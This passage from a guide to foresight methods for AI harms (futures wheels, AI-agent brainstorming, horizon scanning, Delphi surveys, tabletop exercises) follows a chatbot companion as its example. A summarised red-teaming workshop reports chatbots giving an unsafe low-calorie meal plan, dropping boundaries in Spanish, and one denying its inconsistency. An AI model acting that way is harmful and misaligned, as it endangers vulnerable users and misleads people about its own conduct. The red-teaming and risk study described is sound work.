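One possible harm involves the companion's memory. A man who knows his partner's phone passcode opens her app while she is asleep and asks the character what she has been saying about him. The character remembers everything and is designed to be friendly, so it tells him. He hasn't broken into anything, and to the developer this looks like a normal conversation. The team might add a separate lock for the app, or let users mark subjects the character must never bring up. On the second pass, participants would notice that the man can demand the new code, which is a reason to also let users delete a conversation without leaving a trace.

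For this exercise, the team should also invite someone from a domestic violence charity, who would probably think of the sleeping partner within minutes. The team should restrict who can read the notes, because good notes could also be used as instructions for causing harm.

The method will miss harms that nobody intends, such as the closure of the counselling line. Participants need the Futures Wheel for those.

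### AI agents as participants

Even a well-chosen group will have gaps, and several researchers have tried to fill them with AI agents, here meaning copies of a language model that each act as a participant.

Fröhling and colleagues gave six agents one-word attitudes to AI, ranging from "alarmed" to "enthusiastic", and had each fill in a Futures Wheel without seeing the others' answers. The attitudes were meant to provide balance, as more than 90 per cent of the third-ring entries in a pilot without them were risks. The agents considered four uses of AI: a chatbot companion, a soft toy that answers children's questions about science, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and an imagined app that matches people seeking assisted dying with providers. The researchers ran the procedure 30 times for each use. Depending on the use, an average run produced 86 to 110 consequences, and 27 to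 47 unique risks remained after software removed benefits and duplicates.

For comparison, 42 experts and 42 laypeople made wheels individually. Without AI, the experts produced 7–17 unique risks for each use and the laypeople 14–20. Other participants could ask an AI for suggestions, which raised the experts' total to 23–32 but made little difference to the laypeople's (13–23).

Two further panels of experts rated the risks without knowing their source, with 170 people rating the agents' risks and 120 rating those listed by humans. They judged 93 per cent of the agents' risks to be systemic, which here means having wide effects on markets, public health, rights or society at large. In most of the human lists, fewer than half of the risks were judged systemic. The risks listed by humans scored higher for likelihood and severity but lower for novelty.

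Agents seem to supply the surprising, large-scale risks and people the probable ones. But the agents' high score is partly an effect of their instructions, because their prompts for the third ring drew on a definition of systemic consequences from EU rules on AI, and the raters used a definition with the same origin.

The agents' list for the companion is also less varied than you would expect from the numbers. Fröhling and colleagues print 21 representative risks, and three of them are the same idea, that worse mental health will burden health services, even though the software had already removed duplicates. Another is "pervasive disruptions in international digital commerce", which has little to do with a lonely person chatting with the companion. None of the 21 mentions a counselling line or a council budget. An entry as broad as "social fragmentation" is hard to dispute, but a developer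 can't act on it.

Seven senior specialists reviewed the lists for the other three uses. They liked not having to start from a blank page, and some found risks they had never considered. They set aside other entries because they applied to any AI product, as data breaches do, or because the technology could not plausibly have caused them. They also added 19 risks of their own. One specialist asked what would happen if a child told the toy that someone was hurting them, and whether the school or the police would hear of it. The specialists' additions also included electronic waste from millions of discarded toys. The agents had listed no environmental risks for any of the four uses.

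### Starting a workshop from an AI-generated list

Fröhling and colleagues compared agents with people working alone, so their study gives little evidence about workshops. In *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026) tested whether a list from AI agents helps a group make its own Futures Wheel, again for a chatbot companion.

They generated the list in three stages. First, a language model started from a few roles, such as developer and regulator, and repeatedly suggested other people with a stake in the product. The software then linked these roles in a network with tight clusters and a few long connections, and an agent in each role proposed risks after reading the risks from roles that fed into it. Finally, the software ranked the risks by the network position of the roles that had raised them. One ranking favoured roles with many connections,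 and another favoured bridging roles, which often lie on the shortest path between two others. Risks from the well-connected roles had the best combined score for qualities such as plausibility and severity, while risks from the bridging roles scored highest for novelty.

In the workshop test, 40 young chatbot users, mostly from non-Western backgrounds, formed 11 teams. Five teams began with risks that AI practitioners had written in earlier workshops. The other six began with the same number of risks from the agents. All of them then made a three-ring wheel. The average number of risks per team was:

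| Starting list | First ring | Second ring | Third ring | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by practitioners | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 15.6 |
| Generated by agents | 5.2 | 8.7 | 7.2 | 21.1 |

The whole gain of 5.5 risks came in the second and third rings, where societal harm is most likely to appear. Teams with the agents' list named more than twice as many socioeconomic and environmental risks (5.6 against 2.4). They named slightly fewer privacy and security risks (1.0 against 1.5), the kind practitioners tend to think of first.

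This is encouraging, but the study is small. With only six teams in a group, one team listing 12 extra risks raises the group's average by two. Zhou and colleagues call the difference significant, but their main text gives averages without a statistical test. They also counted and classified the risks without having anyone judge whether they were plausible, so any far-fetched entries in a team's outer rings would count too. Because every team started from a list, the experiment cannot show whether teams do better with an AI-generated list than with a blank page.

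A separate comparison shows that the agents may miss many risks. In eight workshops, 45 practitioners produced 244 risks for a companion. Only 108 (44 per cent) matched anything that the AI systems in the study generated. The other 136 presumably included both poor ideas and good ones, but a team that relied on the software would have seen none of them.

The matching also weakens the claim about novelty. Zhou and colleagues report that their method scored about 1.1 points higher for novelty, on a five-point scale, than a single prompt to a language model. But the comparison used only the 108 practitioner risks that had a match, so it gave no credit for ideas that no practitioner had thought of. One of the top-scoring risks, raised by a simulated parent, was that users would come to rely on the companion and fail to develop real relationships. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that researchers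 had already documented that harm.

### Thousands of scenarios, and who checks them

Software can list risks far faster than people can read them. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (August 2026) studied AI agents that do or assist with office work. They took 2,078 tasks from a US government database of occupations and, for each task, asked a language model for up to five ways an agent could cause harm. This produced 8,356 scenarios.

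Forty-five workers from ten occupations each rated ten scenarios about their own job. Workers in the same occupation rated the same ten, so together they rated only about 100 of the 8,356 scenarios, or little more than 1 per cent. A second language model, from another company, rated all of them.

| Average rating out of 5 | Workers | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | 4.03 | 4.81 |
| Connection to the task | 3.94 | 4.60 |
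| Usefulness | 3.70 | 3.38 |
| Originality | 2.96 | 1.80 |
| Rarity | 3.00 | 1.28 |

The model rated the scenarios as more plausible and much less original than the workers did. La Malfa and colleagues suggest that it recognised patterns from its vast training text, whereas the risks were fairly new to the workers, whose jobs were at stake. A workshop could benefit from both views, since a risk that is familiar in the research literature may still be new to the product team. But the model's high plausibility ratings are weak evidence that a scenario could happen. Language models wrote the scenarios and also rated nearly all of them, so the models could share blind spots.

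Mistaken actions by agents made up 30.6 per cent of the scenarios, and the gradual loss of workers' skills and oversight another 21.3 per cent. La Malfa and colleagues warn that these figures describe their collection of scenarios and do not estimate how often such things happen at work. Risks to the functioning of society made up just 0.4 per cent, or 34 scenarios, which the researchers attribute to their method of asking about one job task at a time.

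Fröhling and colleagues asked for systemic consequences and mostly got them, whereas La Malfa and colleagues asked about tasks and got almost nothing about society. The studies differ in other ways, but the starting question clearly matters a lot. If the companion's team asks a model what could go wrong when the character answers a message, the model will list problems such as wrong answers and leaked secrets. To get consequences that involve councils and counselling lines, the team has to ask what could happen if a million people used the companion for a year.

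### What to leave to people

For the companion, the safest approach is to let people write the first ring on their own. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the agents' list made no difference to that ring. People who know the counselling line or live with a heavy user of the app will also start from details that a model doesn't have. Fröhling and colleagues also recommend starting from individual experience and working upwards, because people can otherwise overlook small harms.

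AI is more useful for the second and third rings. The facilitator could ask a model for ten further consequences of each entry the group has kept, preferably with a prompt that names neglected subjects such as the environment. A suggestion should go onto the wheel only if a participant can explain, in their own words, how one step would lead to the next. This would remove most of the grand but empty entries. A model can also group similar entries and type up the chains, provided that someone checks what it has merged.

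Simulated participants can also help organisers decide whom to recruit before the workshop, as Zhou and colleagues propose. If a simulated mental health advocate raises many of the serious risks, for example, the organisers have a reason to pay to recruit a real one.

People should decide which branches to prune, how likely a chain is and which harms would be intolerable. Experts disagree about these things too, as the raters in the Farsight study did, but they can explain their reasons when asked and can find out more. Replacing the people would also lose much of the value of meeting. The specialists whom Fröhling and colleagues interviewed described the search for risks as a way for people to uncover hidden assumptions and take ownership of later decisions. A budget officer who has helped to trace how a counselling line could end up closed may go back to the council and question how it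 measures need. The officer is unlikely to do that after reading the same chain of events in a generated report.

Simulated participants cannot give consent or testimony for real people. Zhou and colleagues say that their tool's output must not replace evidence from the people affected in organisations' submissions to auditors or regulators. The companion's team should therefore label every entry on its wheel with its origin, so a reader can tell a volunteer's account of her night shifts from a model's guess about them.

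## Scanning for early signs and surveying experts

A workshop records what a dozen people could imagine on one day. Over the following year, a phone maker might put a free companion on every handset, or the council might change how it funds the counselling line, and the group may have thought of neither when it drew its wheel. Horizon scanning, the search for early signs of change, can continue after the workshop ends. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases* (2025), for example, describes how public health teams can use it to watch for outbreaks.

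AI developers have a particular reason to look beyond their own models. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), many leading companies' safety frameworks focus on what a model can do, such as help with weapons, and are less systematic about the setting in which people use it.

### How a scan works

A small team can run a scan in five steps:

1. Fix the question and the time span. The companion's team might ask, "What could leave people without human help in a crisis over the next two years, and what would we change if we saw it coming?"
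2. Collect signs from research, incident reports, markets and users, and log each one with its date and source.
3. Sort and score them. Members merge signs of the same change, then each person privately scores how much the change would matter and how good the evidence is. The two scores stay separate, because a rumour of a severe harm calls for a different response from solid evidence of a mild one.
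4. Discuss the scores, especially those far from the rest, and score again.
5. Give each chosen sign an owner and a trigger, meaning a condition that the team agrees in advance will lead to action.

The fourth step is easy to skip, but skipping it would be a mistake. In an invented example, five people score the importance of a phone maker's plan to pre-install a companion. Their scores are 2, 2, 3, 2 and 5 out of 5, an average of 2.8. The 5 comes from a volunteer on the counselling line, who explains that most night-time callers ring from bed, on the phone already in their hand. The group then scores the plan again and gives it 3, 4, 4, 3 and 5, an average of 3.8. Without the discussion, this sign might have dropped off the list because only one person knew why it mattered.

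The most detailed recent guide to this work is the World Economic Forum's *Preparing for the Future* (June 2026). It divides foresight for digital safety into six pillars: frame and govern, sense, model, assess readiness, install early warning, and synthesize. Horizon scanning is part of the "sense" pillar. The "synthesize" pillar produces a short "harm card", which a team uses to choose among four responses. The team can tighten protections that already work, test those it is unsure of, build new ones, or, when it understands neither the harm nor the remedy, set triggers and listen carefully.

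The World Economic Forum advises people scanning for early signs of harm to watch for changes in what tools can do cheaply, who profits from abuse, how products reach people, and how abusers get around controls. A small team should follow one to three harms at a time, with three to eight indicators for each. AI can collect, translate and group the signs, but a person should decide what they mean.

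The advice is sensible, but it is based on interviews and workshops with practitioners, and the guide reports no test of whether organisations that follow it notice harms sooner. The guide also concentrates on changes outside the product, and its running example is a fraudster's kit for imitating people's voices and faces. The counselling line would lose its callers because the companion had done what its developer wanted, so the team also has to scan for the effects of its own success.

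### Three signs and their triggers

For the companion, the team might choose these three signs (all figures are illustrative):

| Sign | Trigger | Owner | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night-time calls to the counselling line, normally 400 a week | Fewer than 1,440 calls in four weeks, with no fall in night-time hospital visits for mental health crises | Partnerships manager, using the line's figures | Warn the council that the app may explain the fall, and pay for a survey of need before the next budget |
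| Users who spend over three hours a day with the companion, 2 per cent in the trial | 4 per cent in any age group for two weeks running | Head of product | Switch off messages that invite users back for 30 days, and interview some of the users |
| Public bodies that treat companions as a substitute for counsellors | One council or health service announces such a plan | Policy lead | Meet the local council within two weeks |

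The first trigger turns the prediction from the team's premortem into a standing check. It covers four weeks because weekly figures vary by chance. If calls arrive independently at an average of 400 a week, the weekly number will typically vary by about 20, the square root of 400. A trigger set at 360 calls in a single week, 10 per cent below normal, would then go off about once a year when nothing had changed. Over four weeks the average is 1,600 calls and the typical variation only 40, so a 10 per cent fall would almost never happen by chance. However, the longer period can delay the warning by up to a month. Calls also rise and fall with holidays and the weather, so the team would need to adjust the normal level for the season.

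The second trigger applies to each age group separately because a serious problem in one group can have little effect on the average. If teenagers make up a tenth of users and the proportion of teenagers who are very heavy users rises from 2 to 10 per cent, while the proportion among other users stays at 2 per cent, the overall figure rises only to 2.8 per cent.

A single announcement is enough for the third trigger. The World Economic Forum generally prefers combinations of conditions because one data point can be misleading, but here a false alarm would only lead to an unnecessary meeting.

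The drawbacks of caution, such as a delayed feature, are immediate and fall on the company, whereas the harm from waiting comes later and often falls on other people, so a team that decides under pressure will tend to wait for more evidence. Agreeing on the action in advance helps to counter this. The World Economic Forum recommends that each trigger specify who may act on it, what they will do, whether they can undo it and when they will review it. It also recommends "sentinels", people with a direct route to decision-makers who can report what no indicator measures. For example, a volunteer might notice that several callers have apologised for ringing because their companion usually deals with this sort of thing.

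### Canaries for a feared event

Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, propose a narrower search than scanning, one that starts from a single feared event and works backwards. Experts list the milestones that would have to come before the event, then draw arrows to show which milestones make others possible. A milestone with many outgoing arrows, or one that every route to the event passes through, becomes a "canary", an early warning sign named after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air.

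One example is voter manipulation. Researchers would interview people who run online influence campaigns and ask what holds them back. They might say that targets stop chatting once they realise they are talking to a bot. Language experts would then map the advances that could make bots more convincing, and regulators would watch the advances that most of the others depend on.

That early warning sign has since appeared. The World Economic Forum now treats convincing language and long conversations as ordinary abilities of AI models. But a sign of this kind shows only that manipulation has become easier. Whether manipulation changes an election also depends on voters, parties and the press, which a map of technical milestones leaves out.

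A map for the companion should therefore include institutions. Long-term memory might have several outgoing arrows, because a character that remembers last month's conversation can become a confidant, a habit and then a substitute for calling the line. Every route to the line's closure also passes through the council's budget vote. A notice that the line is on the agenda would be a very good canary, but it might arrive only three weeks before the vote.

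Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge this problem of short notice and several others, including that experts will get some of the arrows wrong and that publishing a list of key milestones could help researchers reach them sooner. They would rather accept some false alarms than miss an important change. They drew their example maps themselves and left a full trial to others, so the method remains a proposal. It also cannot help teams prepare for events they haven't thought of.

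### The Delphi survey

When there is little data, a team may have to ask experts. In a Delphi survey, experts answer the same questions several times without knowing who gave which answer. Between rounds, the organisers show them the spread of answers and the reasons behind them, and the experts may revise their own answers. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous professor to sway the group. Sharing reasons also removes disagreements that arise only because experts read a question differently.

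Suppose twelve people estimate the chance that the counselling line will lose a quarter of its night-time calls within two years, and their answers range from 5 to 60 per cent. When they explain their reasons, it may turn out that those with low estimates thought users would have to pay for the app. Once they learn that it is free, some will raise their estimates. Any remaining gap is more likely to reflect real disagreement.

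The largest recent example for AI is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, nearly all with at least two years' experience of work on AI risk. Of these, 214 (79 per cent) completed all three rounds, which were held in September, October and November 2025. The survey covered 24 risks from an existing taxonomy. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

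For each risk, experts spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this once on the assumption that nobody takes further measures against AI risks, and once on the assumption that governments and companies make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, losses of over $100 billion, or a global collapse of democracy. The five risks with the highest average severity were:

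| Risk | Average severity out of 5 | Chance of catastrophe, no further measures (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

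"Competitive dynamics" here means a race between developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems. The order in the table means little, since only 0.05 points separate the top from the bottom and the intervals overlap heavily. Without further measures, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. With pragmatic measures, five stayed above 10 per cent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, centralisation of power, inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm.

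These percentages are less alarming than they seem, because the definition of catastrophe is so broad. Losses of $100 billion over five years come to $20 billion a year, and many small harms could add up to that without any single disaster. One expert argued that it would be hard to keep the harm from AI discrimination below that annual figure. Saeri and colleagues first set the threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some risks already cause more damage than that every year.

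### How far the experts disagreed

Averages also hide a wide spread of opinion. If nine experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 5 per cent and one puts it at 95, the average is 14 per cent, which none of them believes. In the survey, most experts expected at least substantial harm but differed sharply over how likely the worst outcomes were. They disagreed more about risks without a track record, such as dangerous capabilities and AI systems that pursue their own goals, than about risks with one, such as cybercrime.

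The experts also chose the three risks that worried them most, this time from the full list. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared in only 26.8 per cent of their top threes, followed by centralisation of power at 23.5 per cent and disinformation and influence at 22.1 per cent.

The category closest to the companion is "overreliance and unsafe use", which includes emotional dependence and weaker social ties. It came eighth among the experts' worries but only twentieth for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may have worried about things the severity scale didn't fully capture. That seems plausible, since the scale lists ten areas of harm, including property damage, privacy and democratic norms, but doesn't list loneliness or dependence separately. The companion's team should keep looking for these harms despite the low severity ranking.

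### Who is responsible and who is vulnerable

The experts agreed much more about who is vulnerable. They rated AI users and people indirectly affected by AI as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks. But they gave the people indirectly affected only minimal to moderate responsibility for addressing most of these risks. They assigned the main responsibility to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They rated those developers as moderately to highly vulnerable too, mostly through lawsuits, regulation and damage to their reputation.

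Callers to the counselling line who don't use the app fit this pattern closely, since they have no say over the companion's design.

A gap of this kind is normal in other industries. Airline passengers, for example, are vulnerable to crashes but aren't expected to inspect the engines. Saeri and colleagues point out that aviation closes the gap with mandatory standards, enforcement and liability, but the equivalents for AI are new or missing. Goodwill alone is a weak safeguard, because developers who spend money on safety bear the cost themselves while others get most of the benefit.

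Not everyone on the panel accepted this division. One expert compared AI to a knife, arguing that if manufacturers were blamed for stabbings, they would make blunt knives. More data won't settle that dispute, because it is about who ought to act. The survey also asked for a single rating of responsibility, which combined who can act, who should act and whose actions contribute to the harm. A developer of general-purpose AI might get a high rating for any of those reasons.

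### What agreement among experts is worth

Experts who still agree after three rounds have kept their view after reading the objections to it, so their agreement is a reasonable guide to what deserves attention first. It is much weaker evidence about what will happen, because experts may agree for reasons that have little to do with the facts, such as having read the same papers or moved towards a majority they saw on the screen. Participants in this survey also saw AI-generated summaries of one another's comments between rounds, so any slant in a summary could have influenced many of them at once.

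The choice of experts also affects the results. Of those whose region is known, 79 per cent came from North America or Europe, and only nine people on the panel worked for a leading AI company. Specialists who volunteer for a survey on AI risk are probably more worried than their colleagues, and each of them rated the severity of risks in their own field. They were not trained forecasters, and Saeri and colleagues cite research in which subject experts often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good records did. Their results are broadly within an order of magnitude of those on forecasting platforms, they add, but with a difference that large, the true chance could be 2 per cent where the panel estimated 20.

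The written reasons may therefore be more useful to a product team than the percentages. If an expert says that the counselling line is safe as long as the council measures need separately from calls, the team can check whether the council does this and add any change in that practice to its list of signs.

### How far ahead to look

Saeri and colleagues chose five years as a compromise. They thought three years would tie experts too closely to what AI can do now, while ten or fifteen would add a lot of uncertainty without making the answers more useful.

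A product team can decide how far ahead to scan based on how long it needs to respond. If the council sets its budget once a year and the line takes nine months to recruit and train volunteers, a warning three months ahead comes too late. The companion's team might review its three signs every month, look two years ahead for changes in public services, and once a year consider slower effects, such as how children who grew up with companions make friends.

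Some critics think it is a mistake to try to anticipate AI's effects over almost any time horizon. The philosopher Seth Lazar, who defended "anticipatory ethics" for AI in 2025, describes their main objections. One is that people who study the effects of very powerful AI repeat the sales pitch of the companies that build it, and draw attention away from harms that are happening now. Another is technological determinism, the assumption that you can predict a technology's effects from its design without considering the institutions and people around it. The critics also point to a poor record of prediction. Some writers expected AI-generated text to destroy democratic institutions on its own, and others expected personalised feeds to show everyone only opinions they already held. Lazar thinks both predictions were too simple.

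Lazar replies that ethicists should stay within a "technological horizon", the range of possible worlds that people can understand reasonably well from today's AI and today's institutions. Within it, they should look for features of a system that make good or bad outcomes more likely, rather than try to predict how everything will turn out. Like Katzman and colleagues, Lazar counts a prevented harm as a success for the people who warned of it. Researchers showed early on that careless machine learning would discriminate against minorities, and Lazar thinks this is why it has done less damage than they feared.

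This is a good answer to the charge of determinism. The claim "If the council funds the line by the number of calls, an app that attracts callers puts the line at risk" is as much about the council as the app, and it can be true even if the line never closes.

The reply to the other objections is less convincing. Lazar says that conditional claims cannot plausibly add to hype, but readers and headline writers often drop the "if", and a serious study of a possibility can make it seem more likely. Lazar calls the complaint about attention "wrong on every level", yet also says that whether one cause takes attention from another is an empirical question. Conditional claims avoid some false predictions only by being harder to test, because if the condition is never met, nobody learns whether the claim was right. As for discrimination, nobody can be sure that the warnings made the difference. Triggers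 help a little, because they commit a team to saying what it expects to see and when.

The horizon is also hard to locate. Lazar suspects that even "transformative" AI, which would rapidly and radically change almost every sector of society, lies inside it, because such systems will probably resemble current ones and will arrive in a world much like today's. That may be true when they first arrive, but the method assumes that institutions stay roughly the same, and by Lazar's own definition transformative AI would soon change them. A council's budget two years from now is a much safer subject, because its rules are already written down and someone at the council can explain them.

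## Scenario writing and tabletop exercises

If night-time calls to the counselling line fall by a tenth, the companion app's developer plans to warn the council that the app may be the cause. The developer assumes the council will then protect the line's funding. But a budget officer short of money could take the warning as proof that residents have found a free alternative, and cut the line sooner.

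Some harms arise only because several organisations react to one another. Suppose a newspaper reports that the companion talked a distressed teenager out of ringing a helpline. The developer responds by making the character end any conversation about despair and show the counselling line's number. If 50,000 users live in the city, each holds five conversations a week and one conversation in 500 triggers the message, the app will show it 500 times a week. If half of those messages lead to a call at night, the line's weekly calls will rise from 400 to 650, perhaps a month after the council cut the number of volunteers (all figures are illustrative). Callers then can't get through, even though the newspaper, the developer and the council each acted defensibly.

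No test of the app would reveal this, because the app is working as designed. Ovadya, who had helped to test GPT-4, said in Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, "red team" member says* (2023) that traditional red teaming mostly protects the system itself, whereas a model like GPT-4 can affect public institutions and trust. To learn how institutions might react, a team can ask people to play the institutions' roles.

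In a tabletop exercise, participants take roles and discuss their responses to a scenario as it unfolds. Unlike in a Futures Wheel, someone playing a budget officer has a budget to balance and may do something that nobody else in the room wants.

### Running a tabletop exercise

A small exercise takes about half a day and has seven steps:

1. Choose a purpose, preferably a question whose answer could change a plan. The companion's team might ask, "If we change how the character responds to people in distress, who will be left without help?"
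2. Assign roles. Each player needs a goal, some powers and a constraint. For example, the budget officer has to save $200,000, and the line's manager has four volunteers a night.
3. Write the starting facts on one page, using real test results and real contracts where possible. Some players can also get a private fact, since organisations in a crisis rarely all know the same things.
4. Prepare new events, often called "injects", to introduce at set times.
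5. Ask for a decision after each event. Players write down who decides, what that person will do and what they wish they knew. Without this step, the discussion tends to drift towards what "someone" ought to do.
6. Hold a debrief as soon as play ends. Players say what surprised them and which events seemed unrealistic.
7. Assign the follow-up. Each gap that the players found gets an owner and a date, and somebody later checks that the fix exists.

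For the companion, the new events might look like this (all invented):

| Minute | New event | Who has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A newspaper reports that the companion talked a distressed teenager out of ringing a helpline | Head of product: leave the character alone, restrict it or shut it down |
| 25 | The character now ends conversations about despair, and the line's calls rise from 400 to 650 a week | Line manager: shorten calls, close early or ask for money |
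| 50 | The council votes on its budget tomorrow, and its latest figures still show calls falling | Budget officer: cut the funding, keep it or postpone the vote |
| 75 | A rival advertises a companion that "never sends you away" | Head of product: keep the restriction or lift it |

The second event makes sense only if the head of product has chosen to restrict the character. If the player shuts down the whole app instead, the facilitator needs a different event, such as thousands of users losing a companion overnight. The rival's advertisement is easy to leave out, but it may be the most important event in the table, because if only one developer does the right thing, it could drive its most vulnerable users to a less careful product.

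### Three exercises and their lessons

*Finding Deepfakes* (Brennan, Sutherlin and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise at the US National Defense University in September 2023. For 90 minutes, students, many of them senior officers, played the AI incident response team of an intelligence agency. The seven roles included a data scientist, a senior analyst, a lawyer and a deputy director. In the scenario, the agency had used an AI tool, FakeFinder, to judge whether a politically explosive video was genuine, and an initial report alleged that the tool performed badly. The moderator then introduced events that raised the stakes, up to an imminent Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

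The officer who played the senior analyst distrusted the tool and tried to gain time for human analysts to check the video. The officer also admits wanting to make sure that any mistake would look like a failure of the tool and not of intelligence. This set the analyst against the data scientist. The deputy director wanted to discuss blame later. With an invasion apparently close, the group went ahead with the intelligence, which turned out to be wrong, and the president's adviser sharply rebuked them.

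Time pressure, and perhaps people protecting their own departments, turned a technical fault into a bad decision. The analyst also thought the group decided slowly because its members came from different classes and barely knew one another. The companion's staff and the council's would have the same problem if they first met during a crisis, so the exercise is useful partly because it introduces them to each other.

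The designers based FakeFinder's faults on real tests, which gave the players realistic problems to argue about. In 2021, IQT, one of the exercise's two developers, had found that one detection model was six times as likely to mistake a real video for a deepfake if the video showed an East Asian face rather than a White one.

The published lessons come from the exercise's designer, teachers and two of its players, and nobody measured whether the students made better decisions afterwards. A moderator can also arrange events so that almost any choice looks foolish. A wrong decision in a game is therefore better evidence of a gap in a procedure than of how often a real team would fail.

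In *Red Teaming Generative AI in Classrooms and Beyond* (Weedon, Skeadas and Amos, 2025), members of the Integrity Institute, an organisation of people who work on online safety, describe a workshop at TrustCon, a conference for trust and safety staff. Participants played users of real chatbots, which acted as a therapist or a history tutor. The organisers call this a tabletop exercise, but it was closer to red teaming, because only the chatbots responded and nobody played a school, a parent or a clinic.

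The chatbots refused openly harmful requests but often missed the risks in innocent-looking ones. One gave a detailed meal plan of under 1,000 calories a day, which could encourage an eating disorder. When participants switched from English to Spanish, models that had kept appropriate boundaries began giving unrequested advice on infidelity, and one denied that its advice had been inconsistent.

Findings like these make good material for a fuller tabletop exercise. The companion's facilitator could read out a real Spanish conversation that went wrong, then ask the line's manager whether anyone on the night shift speaks Spanish. Weedon and colleagues also noticed that some of the harms did not correspond to any risk a company would normally track. These harms are the most likely to be dropped at the follow-up stage, because no department is responsible for them.

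*Violet Teaming in Practice* (Batalis, Connors and colleagues, 2026) describes a third exercise, in which groups of four or five experts followed one imagined AI capability through three sessions of about an hour. The capability would help monitor people and the environment for any disease-causing organism, including unknown ones. The experts first played government advisers choosing what to develop, then well-funded attackers deciding whether to acquire the capability, and finally officials who had to put it into use safely.

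At the time, public debate often focused on the fear that attackers would use biological AI tools to design more dangerous germs. The experts playing attackers found that using AI this way would make their plans slower and more complicated. It seemed more plausible that attackers would corrupt the system's data or hack it to produce false alarms, which could distract from a real attack or destroy confidence in the system. A government that had guarded only against AI-designed germs would have spent its money on the less plausible threat.

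The organisers told participants at the start that a session on solutions would follow, and they believe this made people more open about the problems. The companion's team could easily do the same. However, the exercise was a pilot with an imagined technology and no comparison group, and its result applies only to the capability that the groups discussed.

### Preventing harm or managing the backlash

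In June 2024, US officials, AI companies and cybersecurity firms held their first joint simulation of a cyberattack involving a critical AI system. According to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024), participants concluded that such an attack would require a different response plan from a typical hack.

More recent exercises extend further, to the politics that would follow a disaster. In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, Curi (2026) reported in October that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what would happen after a catastrophic AI event. They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cut off financial services, the internet or even power and water. Many industry insiders expected a major event within six to twelve months. OpenAI said its teams work through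 a range of scenarios as preparation and do not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

The decisions players can make help show whether an exercise is about preventing harm. Players in an exercise focused on prevention might decide who can suspend a model outside working hours, or which hospital gets technical help first. If they mainly decide whom to call in Congress and what to say, they are practicing how to respond to the backlash.

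By that standard, the planning that Curi describes is mostly about the backlash. It includes red teaming for worst cases but focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. The executives want to shape the laws that politicians turn to after a disaster. Better-informed politicians might pass better laws, which could reduce later harm, but this would do little for people who had lost their water supply. The companies also work on prevention in other ways, so Curi's report is not evidence that they neglect prevention. Still, the claim that a company "runs exercises for a catastrophe" is hard to interpret without knowing what the players were deciding.

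The same temptation exists on a smaller scale. An exercise that begins with a newspaper story about the companion could easily turn into two hours of drafting a press statement. The facilitator can prevent this by leaving the press officer out of the first round, or by starting the scenario a month earlier, when calls to the line have begun to fall but no journalist has noticed.

### Stories from laypeople, and a policy simulation

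Scenario writing can involve many more people than a tabletop exercise, where organisers usually choose a few participants because of their jobs. Each person writes a short story about a plausible future, based on developments already visible. The media and AI researchers Kimon Kieslich, Nicholas Diakopoulos and Natali Helberger used the method to explore how people expect generative AI to affect the news, and proposed a list of 50 kinds of harm.

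Writing a story requires details that a list can leave out. Someone who works nights might write about ringing the counselling line at four in the morning, hearing a recorded message and opening the companion app because nothing else is available. The phrase "reduced access to services" would describe the same harm, but the team could not learn from it what time the line needs to be open.

Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, used stories of this kind to compare policies. They chose three harms from the list of 50: political manipulation, unemployment and media sensationalism. They used GPT-4 to write three stories for each harm, set in the United States about five years in the future. Laypeople read the stories, suggested remedies and rated how strongly they wanted each one.

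For political manipulation there were 31 remedies, which makes more than two billion possible combinations (2 to the power of 31). The researchers searched these with a genetic algorithm, a program that repeatedly mixes the best combinations found so far and adds small random changes. For each combination it tried, a language model rewrote the stories as if the remedies were in force. A model with instructions to imitate lay ratings then scored the old and new versions. The program looked for combinations with a high value of

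F = αM − βC + γD

M is the reduction in harm, C the cost and D the public support. The weights α, β and γ let a policymaker decide how much each counts. To calculate M, the researchers gave 65 per cent of the weight to the fall in severity and 35 per cent to the fall in the number of people affected, both scored on five-point scales. For example, if the severity score fell from 4.2 to 2.8 and the score for people affected fell from 3.9 to 2.9, M would be 0.65 × 1.4 + 0.35 × 1.0 = 1.26. The program puts all the components on a common scale before adding them.

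The public support score multiplies a remedy's average priority (1 to 3) by its average agreement (1 to 7), so the maximum is 21. A proposal that publishers should be open about using AI in stories scored 19.74, and the researchers, who judged costs themselves, considered it cheap. Legal action against news organisations that spread fake news scored 13.92, but the researchers treated it as unworkable in a democracy with a free press.

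Changing the weights made a large difference. Averaged over the three harms, the results included these:

| What counts | Remedies chosen | Fall in severity (five-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm reduction only | 11 | 1.76 |
| Harm reduction and cost, equally | 3 | 1.67 |
| Harm reduction, cost and public support, equally | 1 | 1.28 |

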